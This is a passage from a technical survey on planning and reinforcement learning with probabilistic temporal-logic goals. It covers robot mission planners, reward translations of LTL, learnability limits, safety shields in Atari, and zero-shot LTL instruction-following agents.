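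| G F a ∧ G F b | keep visiting both places | 3 |
| F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | deliver coffee and avoid the decoration | 4 |
| F r₁ ∧ F r₂ ∧ … ∧ F r₁₀ | visit ten rooms in any order | 1,024 |
| F(r₁ ∧ F(r₂ ∧ … F r₁₀)) | visit ten rooms in a given order | 11 |

For the shorter formulas, the size of the MDP is usually the bigger problem. The MDP for the earlier robot on a grid with 14 doors had about 1.6 million states. The coffee formula increases this to at most 6.6 million, and the actual number may be much smaller because the product includes only reachable pairs.

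Long lists of goals take more computation. For visiting ten rooms in any order, the limit is about 1.7 billion states, compared with 18 million for a given order. A designer can greatly reduce the computation by fixing the order, but this changes the task. Every run that satisfies the ordered formula also satisfies the unordered one, but not the other way round, so the agent's best probability of success may fall. In a model like the hub, that probability stays the same because every order of visits involves the same risk. In a building where some routes close behind the agent, the wrong order could make the task impossible.

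## Planning with PLTL goals when the model is known (from 2009)

Verification uses a policy that attains P_max only to show the best case, but a roboticist can use it as a plan. The designer writes the mission as a formula, a program computes the policy most likely to satisfy it, and the robot follows that policy.

### From exact maps to noisy robots

Robot motion planning traditionally meant getting from A to B without hitting anything. In the 2000s, roboticists began using LTL for richer missions, such as visiting places in a given order or patrolling them forever. They divided the robot's surroundings into regions and drew a map of where each action leads. If every action has one outcome, a plan is a path through the product of the map and the automaton.

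Real sensors and motors are less reliable. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, show a simulated robot that tries to turn right at a junction but misses the turn because it can't identify the road on the right from its laser readings.

One remedy is to list all the possible outcomes of each action, without probabilities, and look for a plan that works whatever happens. Like Pnueli's standard, this requires every run to satisfy the goal, so the planner returns no plan if the robot could keep missing the turn. If the outcomes have probabilities, the planner can return the plan most likely to succeed.

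### A patrol with uncertain labels

*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) presents a planning method for arbitrary LTL missions. It also treats the labels as uncertain. For example, a loading bay may or may not have a parcel in it, and the robot finds out only when it gets there. Each state of the MDP therefore consists of a region and the labels the robot observes in it.

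In their example, a robot collects assignments in region 13. With probability 0.4 it has to observe an event in region 9, and otherwise one in region 7. The event in region 7 is always there, but the one in region 9 is there on only 80% of visits. The robot must finish each assignment before it collects the next, and must keep collecting them for ever:

G F pickup ∧ G(pickup ∧ ¬observe9 → X(¬pickup U event7)) ∧ G(pickup ∧ observe9 → X(¬pickup U event9))

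The MDP has 15 states and the Rabin automaton has 52, so their product has 780. A laptop took about seven seconds to find that P_max is 1. A robot that keeps returning to region 9 almost surely sees the event there.

Ding and colleagues chose the transition probabilities arbitrarily, so the example shows that the method works on a computer but doesn't show that it predicts what a robot will do. The policy also ignores time. Once the robot is in an accepting end component, it takes all the permitted actions in turn, even if the resulting route is roundabout.

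### Predicted and observed success

*Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta) uses PCTL instead, which allows one probability bound to be nested inside another. For example, a specification can require a robot to avoid every region from which it is too likely to reach somewhere dangerous. Unlike in verification, a bound holds in a state if *some* policy meets it.

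Their reading suits planning, but policies that meet different bounds may conflict. The algorithm in the 2012 paper accepts a solution to a conjunction of two bounds only if the policies it has found for each bound choose the same actions. For example, suppose the robot that can dash or be careful must satisfy P≥0.9[F t] and P≥0.6[X t]. The best policy for F t is to be careful, but only dashing satisfies the bound on X t. The algorithm therefore finds no solution, although always dashing satisfies both bounds. Lahijanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss solutions in this way.

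They tested their predictions on a small wheeled robot in a maze of nine corridors and five intersections. Radio tags on the floor told the robot which region it was in. Each state of the MDP includes both the previous and current regions, because the outcome of a turn depends on the direction the robot comes from. This gives 34 states. To estimate the transition probabilities, they simulated every available action 500 times in each state. They then computed the best policy for each mission, simulated it 500 times and, for two missions, ran it 35 times on the real robot. They tried the other two missions in the table in a larger simulated maze.

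| Mission | Predicted | Simulated | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach destination 1 through safe regions, or less safe ones that have medical supplies | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Reach destination 1 through safe or less safe regions | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| Reach destination 1, avoiding unsafe regions and any step with at least a 0.5 chance of entering a less safe one | 0.152 | 0.118 | – |
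| Reach destination 1 and then destination 2, with restrictions on the route | 0.259 | 0.244 | – |

The predictions are close, and even a low predicted chance of success is useful. The designer can learn before the robot moves that the best plan for the first mission fails more than three times in four. Dropping the condition about medical supplies roughly triples the chance of success.

The test on the real robot provides limited evidence because it used few runs. The rates correspond to 8 and 22 successes in 35 runs, which are compatible with true rates from about 0.12 to 0.39 and from about 0.46 to 0.77. Lahijanian and colleagues report that statistical tests found no significant difference between the robot and the simulator, but tests on so few runs would detect only large differences. They attribute the gaps between prediction and simulation to effects of the robot's earlier route that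 the model leaves out. Chance could also explain most of these gaps, since none is much larger than two standard errors.

Building the model was the slowest step. The simulations for this took about eight hours, while computing a policy took about 0.06 seconds for even the most demanding missions.

### When the whole task is impossible

In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019), Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues planned for robots that do errands in buildings full of people. They used *co-safe* LTL, which covers tasks that a finite run can complete. F dock is co-safe, but G F base and G ¬stairs are not, because no finite run can show that they are true.

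In the main example, a robot has to check three rooms while avoiding a fire exit, and each room's door is open with probability 0.9. If the robot takes the direct route, it ends up at the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the best policy takes a detour and completes the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

Once the robot finds a door closed, the formula is certain to be false, so every action has zero probability of success. The planner only maximises that probability, which continuing can't raise, and in this example the robot stops. But whoever sent the robot would presumably want it to check the other rooms.

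Lacerda and colleagues therefore rank three objectives: maximising the probability of completing the task, then maximising expected progress, then minimising expected time. They measure progress by how close the automaton is to an accepting state. A robot that carries on after finding a closed door and one that stops both complete the task with probability 0.729, but the first checks 2.7 rooms on average and the second about 2.44.

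They tested an alternative, weighted skipping, which assigns a penalty for ignoring each part of the task. It can handle choices that a progress measure can't, such as entering a forbidden region to reach an important goal. However, it needs a much larger product, and their implementation ran out of memory with eight rooms in the model.

The planner ran on real robots for up to four months, at sites that included an elder-care facility in Vienna and offices in England. It used transition probabilities and travel times learned from the robot's experience at different times of day. The largest site covered more than 2,000 square metres and had four doors that someone had to hold open for the robot. A delivery task there gave a product with 16,672 states, and building the model and producing a policy the robot could execute took under seven seconds in total.

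These deployments are good evidence that such planning is practical on a working robot, but weaker evidence that the probabilities were right. Checking the probabilities would require comparing predicted with observed success rates, as Lahijanian and colleagues did. Lacerda and colleagues refer readers to an earlier article for details of the deployments.

### Several requirements with different thresholds

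The room-checking task could also have a separate bound for each room. The robot that carries on checks each room with probability 0.9, while the one that stops reaches its third room with probability only 0.729. If the bound for each of the three rooms were 0.9, only the robot that carries on would meet all three.

Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, plan for specifications of this kind, which they call multi-objective PLTL. Every action has a cost, and the run ends when the agent reaches a goal state, which it must do with probability 1. The planner looks for a policy that minimises expected cost while keeping the probability of each LTL formula within a given interval.

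One of their test problems involves two robots, Wall-E and Eve, in a corridor with a row of rooms. Wall-E has to get to the far end, and there are five further requirements:

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robots are together at some point | at least 0.5 |
| Once together, they stay together | 1 |
| Eve is never more than three steps from a room until they are together | at least 0.8 |
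| Eve visits the first three rooms | 1 |
| Wall-E visits no room twice, except possibly the last | at least 0.8 |

No single bound on the conjunction of these formulas can replace the separate bounds. A bound of 1 would force the robots to meet every time, while a bound of 0.5 would let Eve miss her rooms half the time. But as in the coffee example, the requirements may fail in different runs, so the separate bounds guarantee only that all five hold together in at least 10% of runs.

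The lowest-cost policy may have to be randomised here too, just as the earlier robot needed a random first move to satisfy two bounds at once. Nothing in the corridor is random until the robots are together, so under a deterministic policy they meet with probability 0 or 1. Suppose the lowest-cost plan in which they meet costs 16 and the lowest-cost plan in which they don't costs 10. A deterministic policy can satisfy the first requirement only at a cost of 16, but a policy that chooses between the two plans with a fair coin satisfies it exactly, at an expected cost of 13.

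### Searching without building the whole product

The usual method builds a deterministic automaton for every formula and combines them all with the MDP before it starts to plan. With five formulas, the product may be far too large. Baumgartner and colleagues build only the parts that a good plan might use:

1. Start with the initial state and the formulas.
2. Find the cheapest policy on the states explored so far that might still satisfy every bound. At the edge of the explored part, use optimistic estimates of the remaining cost and of the chance of satisfying each formula.
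3. Explore further from the edge states that this policy reaches, and work out what remains of each formula there.
4. Repeat until the policy leads only to goal states.

The final policy is optimal because the estimated costs never exceed the true costs. If a plan through unexplored states had a lower cost, the search would have selected it. Step 2 is a linear programme whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The probability of a formula is the sum of the probabilities of ending in goal states where it is true, so each bound on that probability becomes a linear constraint.

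Because every run ends in a goal state, the search also avoids doubly exponential worst-case complexity, but it can't handle endless missions. Baumgartner and colleagues evaluate a formula as if the last state repeated forever, so G F base means only that the run ends at the base.

They compared several versions of their search with PRISM on the Wall-E problem, with four to seven rooms, and on an assembly line with up to eight machines. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The search methods outperformed PRISM and solved problems that it couldn't, mainly because the deterministic automata were so large. In a five-room problem, the rule about Wall-E's repeat visits needed 2,857 states as a deterministic automaton and 48 as a nondeterministic one. One rule for the assembly line needed 29,979 and 13, respectively.

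Good estimates didn't always save more computation than they required. For the rule about repeat visits with six rooms, the estimate accounted for about 40% of the variables in the linear programme. The best version overall used a cruder estimate for any formula whose automaton had 100 states or more.

### What the model and the labels leave out

Any guarantee from these planners applies to the MDP, and small errors in an MDP can add up. If a plan consists of ten actions that each succeed with probability 0.95, it succeeds with probability 0.60. If each action actually succeeds with probability 0.93, the plan succeeds with probability 0.48.

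Maximising also tends to make predictions too high, because the planner is more likely to choose actions whose success rates it overestimates. In Lahijanian and colleagues' results, three of the four predictions were above the simulated rate, but four predictions are far too few to establish a pattern.

Mistakes about independence can do more damage. Ding and colleagues assume that the event in region 9 is present with probability 0.8 on each visit, regardless of earlier visits. Suppose instead that, for each assignment, the event is present on every visit with probability 0.8 and otherwise on none. The robot still sees the event on 80% of first visits. But each new assignment now has a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance of being impossible, and the robot has to complete infinitely many of them, so P_max falls from 1 to 0.

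The labels can also mislead. In the delivery task of Lacerda and colleagues, the robot asks the sender to put an object in its basket and press a button. In the model, the button press counts as proof that the object is there. The formula also counts the task as done if the sender never appears, or if the robot returns the object to the sender before moving away. Both are sensible ways to end the errand, but they mean that the probability of satisfying the formula is not the probability of a delivery. Under the formula alone, the robot could satisfy the task by collecting an object and handing it straight back, so the rules for when each action is available have to exclude this.

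### Mistakes in the formulas

Even specialists write LTL formulas that don't mean what they intend. Ding and colleagues illustrate the logic with the task "find a parking lot and then park", which they write as

F lot ∧ (lot → X park)

The second half has no temporal operator in front of it, so it applies only to the first state. If the robot starts outside the parking lot, it can drive in and straight out again without violating the formula. F(lot ∧ X park) would express the task.

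Another of their examples is about gathering data and then uploading it, again and again:

G F(gather → F upload)

A robot that never gathers anything satisfies this formula, since an implication is true whenever its first half is false. A robot violates the formula only if, from some point on, it gathers at every step and never uploads. A better version is G F gather ∧ G(gather → F upload).

Restricting the logic can cause a mismatch too. Lacerda and colleagues want their robot to always avoid the fire exit, but "always" isn't co-safe, so their formula forbids the exit only until the robot has visited all three rooms.

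English wording can add ambiguity. For example, Eve has to stay near a room "until" the robots are together. If an engineer translates "until" as the operator U, the formula also requires the robots to meet. The 0.8 threshold would then apply to meeting as well, making the separate requirement that they meet with probability 0.5 redundant.

These cases show that such mistakes happen, though not how often. P_max doesn't reveal them, because a formula that is too easy to satisfy also gets a high value. Checking P_min can help, because if it is also 1, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the formula doesn't constrain the agent. For the data-gathering formula, P_min is 1 in any model where the robot has to stop gathering from time to time in order to move.

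### Choosing the threshold

A designer who asks for P_max doesn't have to choose a threshold, which Lacerda and colleagues count as an advantage over a rival method. But because probability comes strictly first, the agent will accept any delay that makes success even slightly more likely. A threshold limits how much delay the agent will accept for a higher chance of success.

Suppose the robot that can dash or be careful takes one step per action and has to finish, either at the target or in the dead end. Always dashing takes one step, while always being careful takes two on average but raises the probability of success from 0.9 to 1. Every mixture of the two policies lies on the straight line between them, so the fastest policy that meets a threshold p between 0.9 and 1 takes 10p − 8 steps on average. Each extra 0.01 of probability adds a tenth of a step. The model gives no reason to prefer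 one threshold over another, so the choice depends on how bad the dead end is compared with a delay.

A planner that minimises cost will also take as much risk as the threshold allows. With a threshold of 0.95, this robot succeeds with probability exactly 0.95, although it could have succeeded every time. The designer should therefore choose a threshold that leaves an acceptable risk of failure, without expecting the agent to exceed it.

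A designer can compute the whole trade-off before choosing a level of safety, to see how much each level would give up on the other objectives. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show such a curve for a mobile robot, with collision avoidance, reaching the target and energy use as the three objectives.

A threshold can sensibly be only as strict as the data behind the model allow. If a fault never occurs in 500 simulations of an action, the fault's true probability could still be as high as about 0.006. A planner may report that a policy built on that action meets a threshold of 0.999, but 500 simulations are too few to support that claim.

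## Learning to satisfy a temporal goal when the model is unknown (2014–2026)

Planners for PLTL goals need every transition probability in advance, but a reinforcement learning agent can learn by trial and error without them. It still has to observe the labels, because it can't learn to reach the dock without information about which states count as the dock.

### Rewards from an automaton

A learning agent maximises reward, so the designer has to turn the formula into rewards. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues did this with a Rabin automaton, rewarding the agent for visiting states that count towards acceptance and penalising it for visiting states that count against it. Most later methods also reward acceptance.

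The agent runs the automaton alongside the environment. In principle it learns on the product of the two, but nobody has to build that product. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Subgoal at a Time* that the agent only needs to update the automaton's current state with the labels observed at each step.

The agent in the hub has to visit rooms a and b, and each trip fails with probability 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches "true". Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. In the copy of the hub where only b remains to be visited, the estimate for going to b approaches 0.9. The estimate for going to a approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the agent would still have to make the trip to b. The agent therefore learns to go to b without being given the probability 0.9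 in advance.

If the automaton is limit-deterministic, the agent also learns when to make its guesses.

### What discounting does to the goal

So far the reward for reaching the goal has not depended on when the agent reaches it, but most learning algorithms discount later rewards. Discounting makes the robot in the earlier example dash when the discount factor γ is below 8/9, even though being careful is more likely to succeed.

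A higher γ fixes this particular robot, but the value it needs depends on the transition probabilities. If each careful attempt succeeds with probability p, where p is below 0.9, always being careful is worth p / (1 − γ(1 − p)). This beats the 0.9 for dashing only if γ is above (0.9 − p) / (0.9(1 − p)):

| Chance that a careful attempt succeeds | γ must be above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.889 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
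| 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 |

A discount factor of 0.99 gives the right policy in the first two rows and the wrong one in the others. The designer can't tell which row applies, because the agent has yet to learn p.

Removing the discount altogether causes a different problem. Suppose the robot can only dash or wait. After a lucky streak, Q-learning might estimate the value of dashing at 0.95 instead of 0.9. Waiting leads back to the same state, so its estimate rises towards 0.95 too. Later failures lower the estimate for dashing, but the estimate for waiting stays high because waiting always leads to a state where the robot can wait again, so the robot waits for ever. This is the end-component problem from value iteration. Even a slight discount fixes it, because each step of waiting then lowers the estimate for waiting.

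### Goals that never end

For goals such as G F base, paying for every visit can give the wrong policy whatever the discount factor. Suppose an agent has two routes:

- the risky route leads to a dead end with probability 0.1, and otherwise keeps the agent at the base in every step;
- the slow route takes the agent to the base in every tenth step, without fail.

The slow route satisfies G F base with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.9. But if every visit to the base earns a reward of 1, the risky route has a higher expected return for every discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, its expected return is about nine times as high, because it visits the base much more often.

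Hahn and colleagues (2019) avoid this by rewarding the agent at most once. After each visit to an accepting state, the episode ends with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it ends this way. A run with infinitely many visits almost surely earns the reward, however far apart the visits are. The goal is again a Reach(S) property, with the rewarded ending as its target.

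The method gives too much reward to runs that visit accepting states for a while and then stop. With ζ = 0.99, a run with 10 visits earns the reward with probability 0.10, and a run with 100 visits earns it with probability 0.63, though both violate the formula. The designer has to choose ζ close enough to 1 that such runs do not matter.

Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors instead. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B, while all other states discount by a factor γ that is much closer to 1. If γ were 1, every run with infinitely many visits to accepting states would have a total discounted reward of exactly 1. With γ_B = 0.99, the risky route has a value of 0.9. The slow route has a value of only 0.53 if γ is 0.999, but 0.92 if γ is 0.9999, which makes it the better choice.

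Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, group these methods with those of Sadigh and colleagues and of Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019). Each method has one or more parameters, and the learned policy becomes optimal for the formula as the parameters approach a limit. How close the parameters must be to that limit depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know.

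### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Yang and colleagues proved that better rewards can't remove this difficulty. They used the standard "probably approximately correct" criterion for learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of P_max. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every MDP.

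An algorithm of this kind exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. X t and F≤k t are finitary, but F t, G ¬d and G F base are not. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

The proof for F h uses two MDPs in which the agent starts in g and has two actions. In one MDP, the first action leads to h with probability p and the second leads to a dead end q with probability p; otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other MDP, the two actions are swapped. An agent reaches h with probability 1 if it always takes the action that can lead there, and with probability 0 if it always takes the other.

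Until a sample leaves g, nothing distinguishes the two MDPs, so any algorithm has at least a 0.5 chance of failing in one of them. N samples from g all stay there with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the failure probability down to δ in both MDPs, the algorithm therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples if p is 0.01 and 16,094 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every MDP. This holds even though the proof lets the algorithm try any action in any state, which a robot in a real building can't do.

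The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that can repeat for ever, and after any number of repetitions, some continuation can still change whether the formula holds. The pattern is "not yet at t" for F t and "still safe" for G ¬d. Yang and colleagues build the two MDPs so that the agent sees this pattern while it stays in the undecided part.

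Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever. The first is safe. In the second, an exit to a hazard opens with probability 0.0001 at each step. If the agent spends 1,000 steps in the second room, it never sees the exit open with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The two rooms would then look equally good to the agent, but the probability of staying safe forever is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second.

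With a deadline, the same mistake does much less harm. The second room is safe for 100 steps with probability 0.99 and for 1,000 steps with probability 0.90. Step-bounded reachability is learnable because an event too rare to appear in enough samples is also unlikely to affect the outcome before the deadline.

Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent earns 1 − γ for each safe step and γ is 0.99, the safe room has a value of 1 and the other room about 0.99. Discounted rewards give little weight to the distant future, which makes them learnable but also distorts the goal. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the methods with adjustable parameters are also learnable as long as the parameters stay fixed.

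They also tested existing algorithms on the two-action MDP, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. With Bozkurt and colleagues' method, using Q-learning, the probability of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased. But the number of samples needed to reach a probability of 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. The other algorithms, and a second environment adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, gave similar results.

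The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out certifying from samples alone that a policy is close to optimal, but it does not prevent agents from learning unbounded goals, which they do in many environments.

### Ways around the limit

One way to get a certificate is to add a deadline, as in F≤k t. Plain LTL is clumsy for this because saying that a holds for 100 steps takes a conjunction of 100 terms. Yang and colleagues cite several languages that express such goals more briefly. The designer still has to choose the deadline, and a deadline can encourage risk-taking, as it did with the robot discussed earlier.

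Knowledge about the environment also helps. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) assume that the agent knows a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, an agent that tries an action 299 times has a chance of less than 5% of missing any particular outcome. Once the agent knows which transitions are possible, graph searches can show what it can achieve with probability 1. But the designer has to justify the figure of 0.01, and a transition like the hidden exit would make it wrong. Fu and Topcu (2014) instead rely on knowing how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state.

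Ashok and colleagues (2019) drop the fixed tolerance. Their algorithm runs for a set time and returns a policy along with the smallest ε it can guarantee. This ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing, but the user can see when that happens.

Littman and colleagues (2017) argue for changing the logic to a discounted version of LTL whose temporal operators can expire at random. If F t expires with probability 1 − γ after each step, the robot's chance of arriving before expiry equals its discounted reward, so the robot again prefers dashing when γ is below 8/9. The distortion remains, but it is now part of the stated goal, where a designer can see it and set a time scale for each operator.

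Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which ignores any finite delay. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step in t, always being careful averages 1 and always dashing averages 0.9, as they should. For G F base, however, rewarding each visit still favours the risky route, which averages 0.9 against 0.1 for the slow route. The translation needs extra memory, for example to give a reward of 1 in every step if the last visit was at most n steps ago. With n = 10, the slow route averages 1 and is preferred, but a slower route would need a larger n. Yang and colleagues note that learning with average rewards also lacks finite-sample guarantees unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

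### What rewards and LTL can each express

Rewards and LTL formulas would not be interchangeable even with unlimited samples. Abel and colleagues identified tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their examples concern sets and rankings of policies, but some ordinary errands are simpler examples.

Suppose the trips from the hub are safe and the agent has to visit both rooms. It could always go to a, always go to b, or alternate. A Markov reward can give one amount for being in a and another for being in b. All three policies enter a room at the same times, so the discounted total for alternating lies between the other two totals, and no choice of amounts makes alternating better than both. Under the formula F a ∧ F b, alternating is best because it is the only one of the three that satisfies the formula. Rewards can make alternating best only if they can depend on the history, for example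 through the automaton's state.

LTL, in turn, cannot express some rankings that rewards can. When neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, a policy produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. A formula can therefore only divide such policies into two groups, so it can never rank three of them in order. If three robots deliver 10, 20 and 30 parcels a day, for example, a reward for each parcel ranks them correctly, but no formula can. Adding a probability threshold doesn't help, because a policy either meets the threshold or doesn't.

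*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows more generally that LTL, reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the others cannot. Reward machines can do this even though they recognise fewer patterns than LTL, because they also attach numbers to the patterns they recognise, which lets them express "more is better".

Many practical tasks need both a reward and a probability bound. For example, a designer who wants an agent to deliver as many parcels as possible, but also wants crashes to be unlikely, could reward each delivery and bound the probability of a crash.

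### Bounding the risk while the agent learns

An agent that learns in the real world can crash while learning, so a bound on the final policy is not enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) try to keep the probability of Reach(S) below a tolerance α throughout training. Here S is a set of unsafe states, and each episode ends after finitely many steps.

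They call a state safe under a policy if the risk, meaning the probability of reaching S from that state, is at most α. Each new policy must keep the risk within α from every state that was safe under the old one, so the safe set never shrinks. To express the risk as an ordinary sum of costs, they add one bit to each state that records whether the agent has already been in S, just as the two-state automaton for Reach(S) does.

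The method divides the unused risk tolerance among the remaining steps of an episode. Suppose the current policy has a risk of 0.04, the tolerance is 0.1, and an episode has 20 steps left on average. Dividing the unused 0.06 by 20 gives an allowance of 0.003 per step. In each state, the new policy may choose a mixture of actions that is riskier than the old policy's by up to this allowance, so the total risk stays within 0.04 + 20 × 0.003 = 0.1. With many states, the algorithm uses the smallest allowance that any safe state would give.

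A cautious agent may never find out that an unfamiliar state is harmless, so Huh and Yang make the exploring agent take as much risk as its limit allows. In their example, an agent in a row of five cells knows that three are safe and assumes that entering either of the other two means certain disaster. It may step into the fourth cell, but rarely enough that the assumed risk stays within 0.1. If it keeps coming back unharmed, it adds the fourth cell to the safe set.

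The guarantee requires a safe initial policy and exact estimates of the risk. In Huh and Yang's version for neural networks, the constraint becomes a penalty and the estimates are approximate, so the proof no longer applies. The bound also covers only one episode at a time. With a risk of 0.1 per episode, the chance of completing 50 independent episodes without an accident is about 0.005. A designer who can tolerate only one accident during all of training needs a much smaller α.

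Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a probability bound to Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces those that look too dangerous. Theirs uses the PCTL requirement

P≥0.9[G≤30 safe]

where "safe" stands for the rules of the particular game. They chose PCTL, according to *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), an earlier version of the work, because the bound lets a designer trade safety against progress.

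The shield has no model of the game at first, so it learns one from experience. At each step, it uses this model to simulate 512 possible futures of 15 steps each under the agent's policy, and a learned estimate of later costs extends the check to 30 steps. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes its proposed action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over. The threshold is 99% rather than 90% to allow for error in the estimate.

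Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent for 10 million steps and counted violations of the rules:

| Game | Some of the rules | No shield | Penalty instead of a shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | don't get hit or overheat | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | don't go out of bounds | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | don't crash the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
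| KungFuMaster | don't lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | don't get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield cut violations by 97% in KungFuMaster, and the agent's best score rose from 97,000 to 117,200. In Enduro, it cut violations by only 21%, and two older learning algorithms without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance, though the largest are very unlikely to be.

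These are good results for a method of reducing accidents, but they don't show that the agents met the bound. The shielded Enduro agent violated the rule about once every 76 steps, or 0.4 times per 30 steps. Unless the violations came in tight clusters, far more than 10% of 30-step stretches contained one. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training, when the learned model is still poor.

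The method's theoretical guarantee is also weaker for a learned model than for a true one. By the method's formulas, 512 simulations with a true model estimate the probability to within 0.09 with more than 99.9% confidence. With a learned model, the confidence is about 75%, provided the model's error in each step is at most 0.003 in every state. Even a perfect shield of this kind would not ensure safety in the long run, because an agent with a 0.9 chance of surviving each stretch of 30 steps has a 0.35 chance of surviving ten of them.

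### Agents that follow new LTL instructions

All these methods train an agent for one goal. Since about 2021, researchers have also trained agents to follow LTL formulas given as instructions without further training, including formulas they have never seen. The aim is to maximise the average probability of success over a distribution of formulas.

A trained policy is hard to apply to a new formula because the formula has a new automaton, whose states the policy was not trained on. LTL2Action, an early method by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the formula as input, so the agent has to learn what the temporal operators mean. Later methods use the automaton to determine what the agent has to do next.

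Guo and colleagues break each formula into subgoals, each with a label to reach and labels to avoid. For (¬office) U kitchen, the only subgoal is to reach the kitchen while avoiding the office. In training, the agent practises random subgoals. When the agent receives a formula, a program builds the automaton and lists the subgoals that lead towards acceptance. The agent then pursues the subgoal with the best estimated prospects and switches to another if it takes too long.

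Two further choices seem to account for much of the method's success. First, the agent treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint, because one wrong step can make the formula permanently false. Second, the program simplifies the agent's observations by merging the distance readings for all colours into two sets, one for regions to reach and one for regions to avoid, since a region's colour no longer matters once the subgoal is fixed.

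Guo and colleagues tested the method, GenZ-LTL, on 16 unseen formulas that a finite run can satisfy. Half were for a 7 × 7 grid of letters and half for a simulated robot among coloured zones. The agent satisfied each formula in 93% to 100% of runs and violated it in at most 2%. DeepLTL, an earlier method by Jackermeier and Abate, had success rates from 71% to 97%.

Pursuing one subgoal at a time is a weakness when one choice affects later ones. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) changed the coloured zones so that all the green ones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 49% to 65% of runs on three tasks that require the robot to plan for this.

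StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of steps that leads to acceptance. Each step is a short Boolean formula, such as "a and not c", so the agent can combine what it has learned about a and c separately. The tests include a simulated warehouse, where one task is to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without putting it down anywhere else on the way.

| Test by Jackermeier and colleagues | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
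|---|---|---|---|
| 5 zone tasks without the need for foresight | 0.93–0.99 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| 3 zone tasks that need foresight | 0.92–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.49–0.65 |
| 10 warehouse tasks | 0.80–0.99 | 0.52–0.99 | 0.06–0.99 |
| 6 warehouse tasks with three conditions at once, after training with at most two | 0.77–0.97 | 0.04–0.78 | 0.45–0.77 |

In the warehouse tasks, GenZ-LTL was run without its simplified observations, which don't work there. Each figure in the table is an average over ten training runs, with 512 episodes per run. StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps but still had high success rates on tasks with up to 12. When GenZ-LTL succeeded in the zone tasks, it often finished sooner than StructLTL, averaging 179 steps on one task compared with 222.

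Discounting affects these agents too. StructLTL receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a violation. When a formula can be satisfied in several ways, it picks the one with the highest estimated discounted reward, which Jackermeier and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the probability of success. For the robot that can dash or be careful, a penalty of 1 for the dead end would reduce the distortion from discounting but not remove it. The penalty would lower the value of dashing to 0.8, so being careful would have the higher value whenever γ is above 3/4, instead of 8/9.

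### How far the instruction-following results reach

*SpecRLBench* (2026), an independent benchmark for agents that follow specifications, finds that success rates consistently fall and violations rise when the formulas come from outside the training distribution, especially if they need longer sequences of subgoals or automata with a new structure.

The ranking of methods also changes between benchmarks. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the harder letter-grid tasks, DeepLTL averaged 0.76 and an older method, GCRL-LTL, averaged 0.65. In *Jaxolotl* (2026), another benchmark, GCRL-LTL averaged 0.94 over ten tasks in the same kind of grid, ahead of DeepLTL's 0.87. The tasks and the code differ, so neither comparison settles which method is better.

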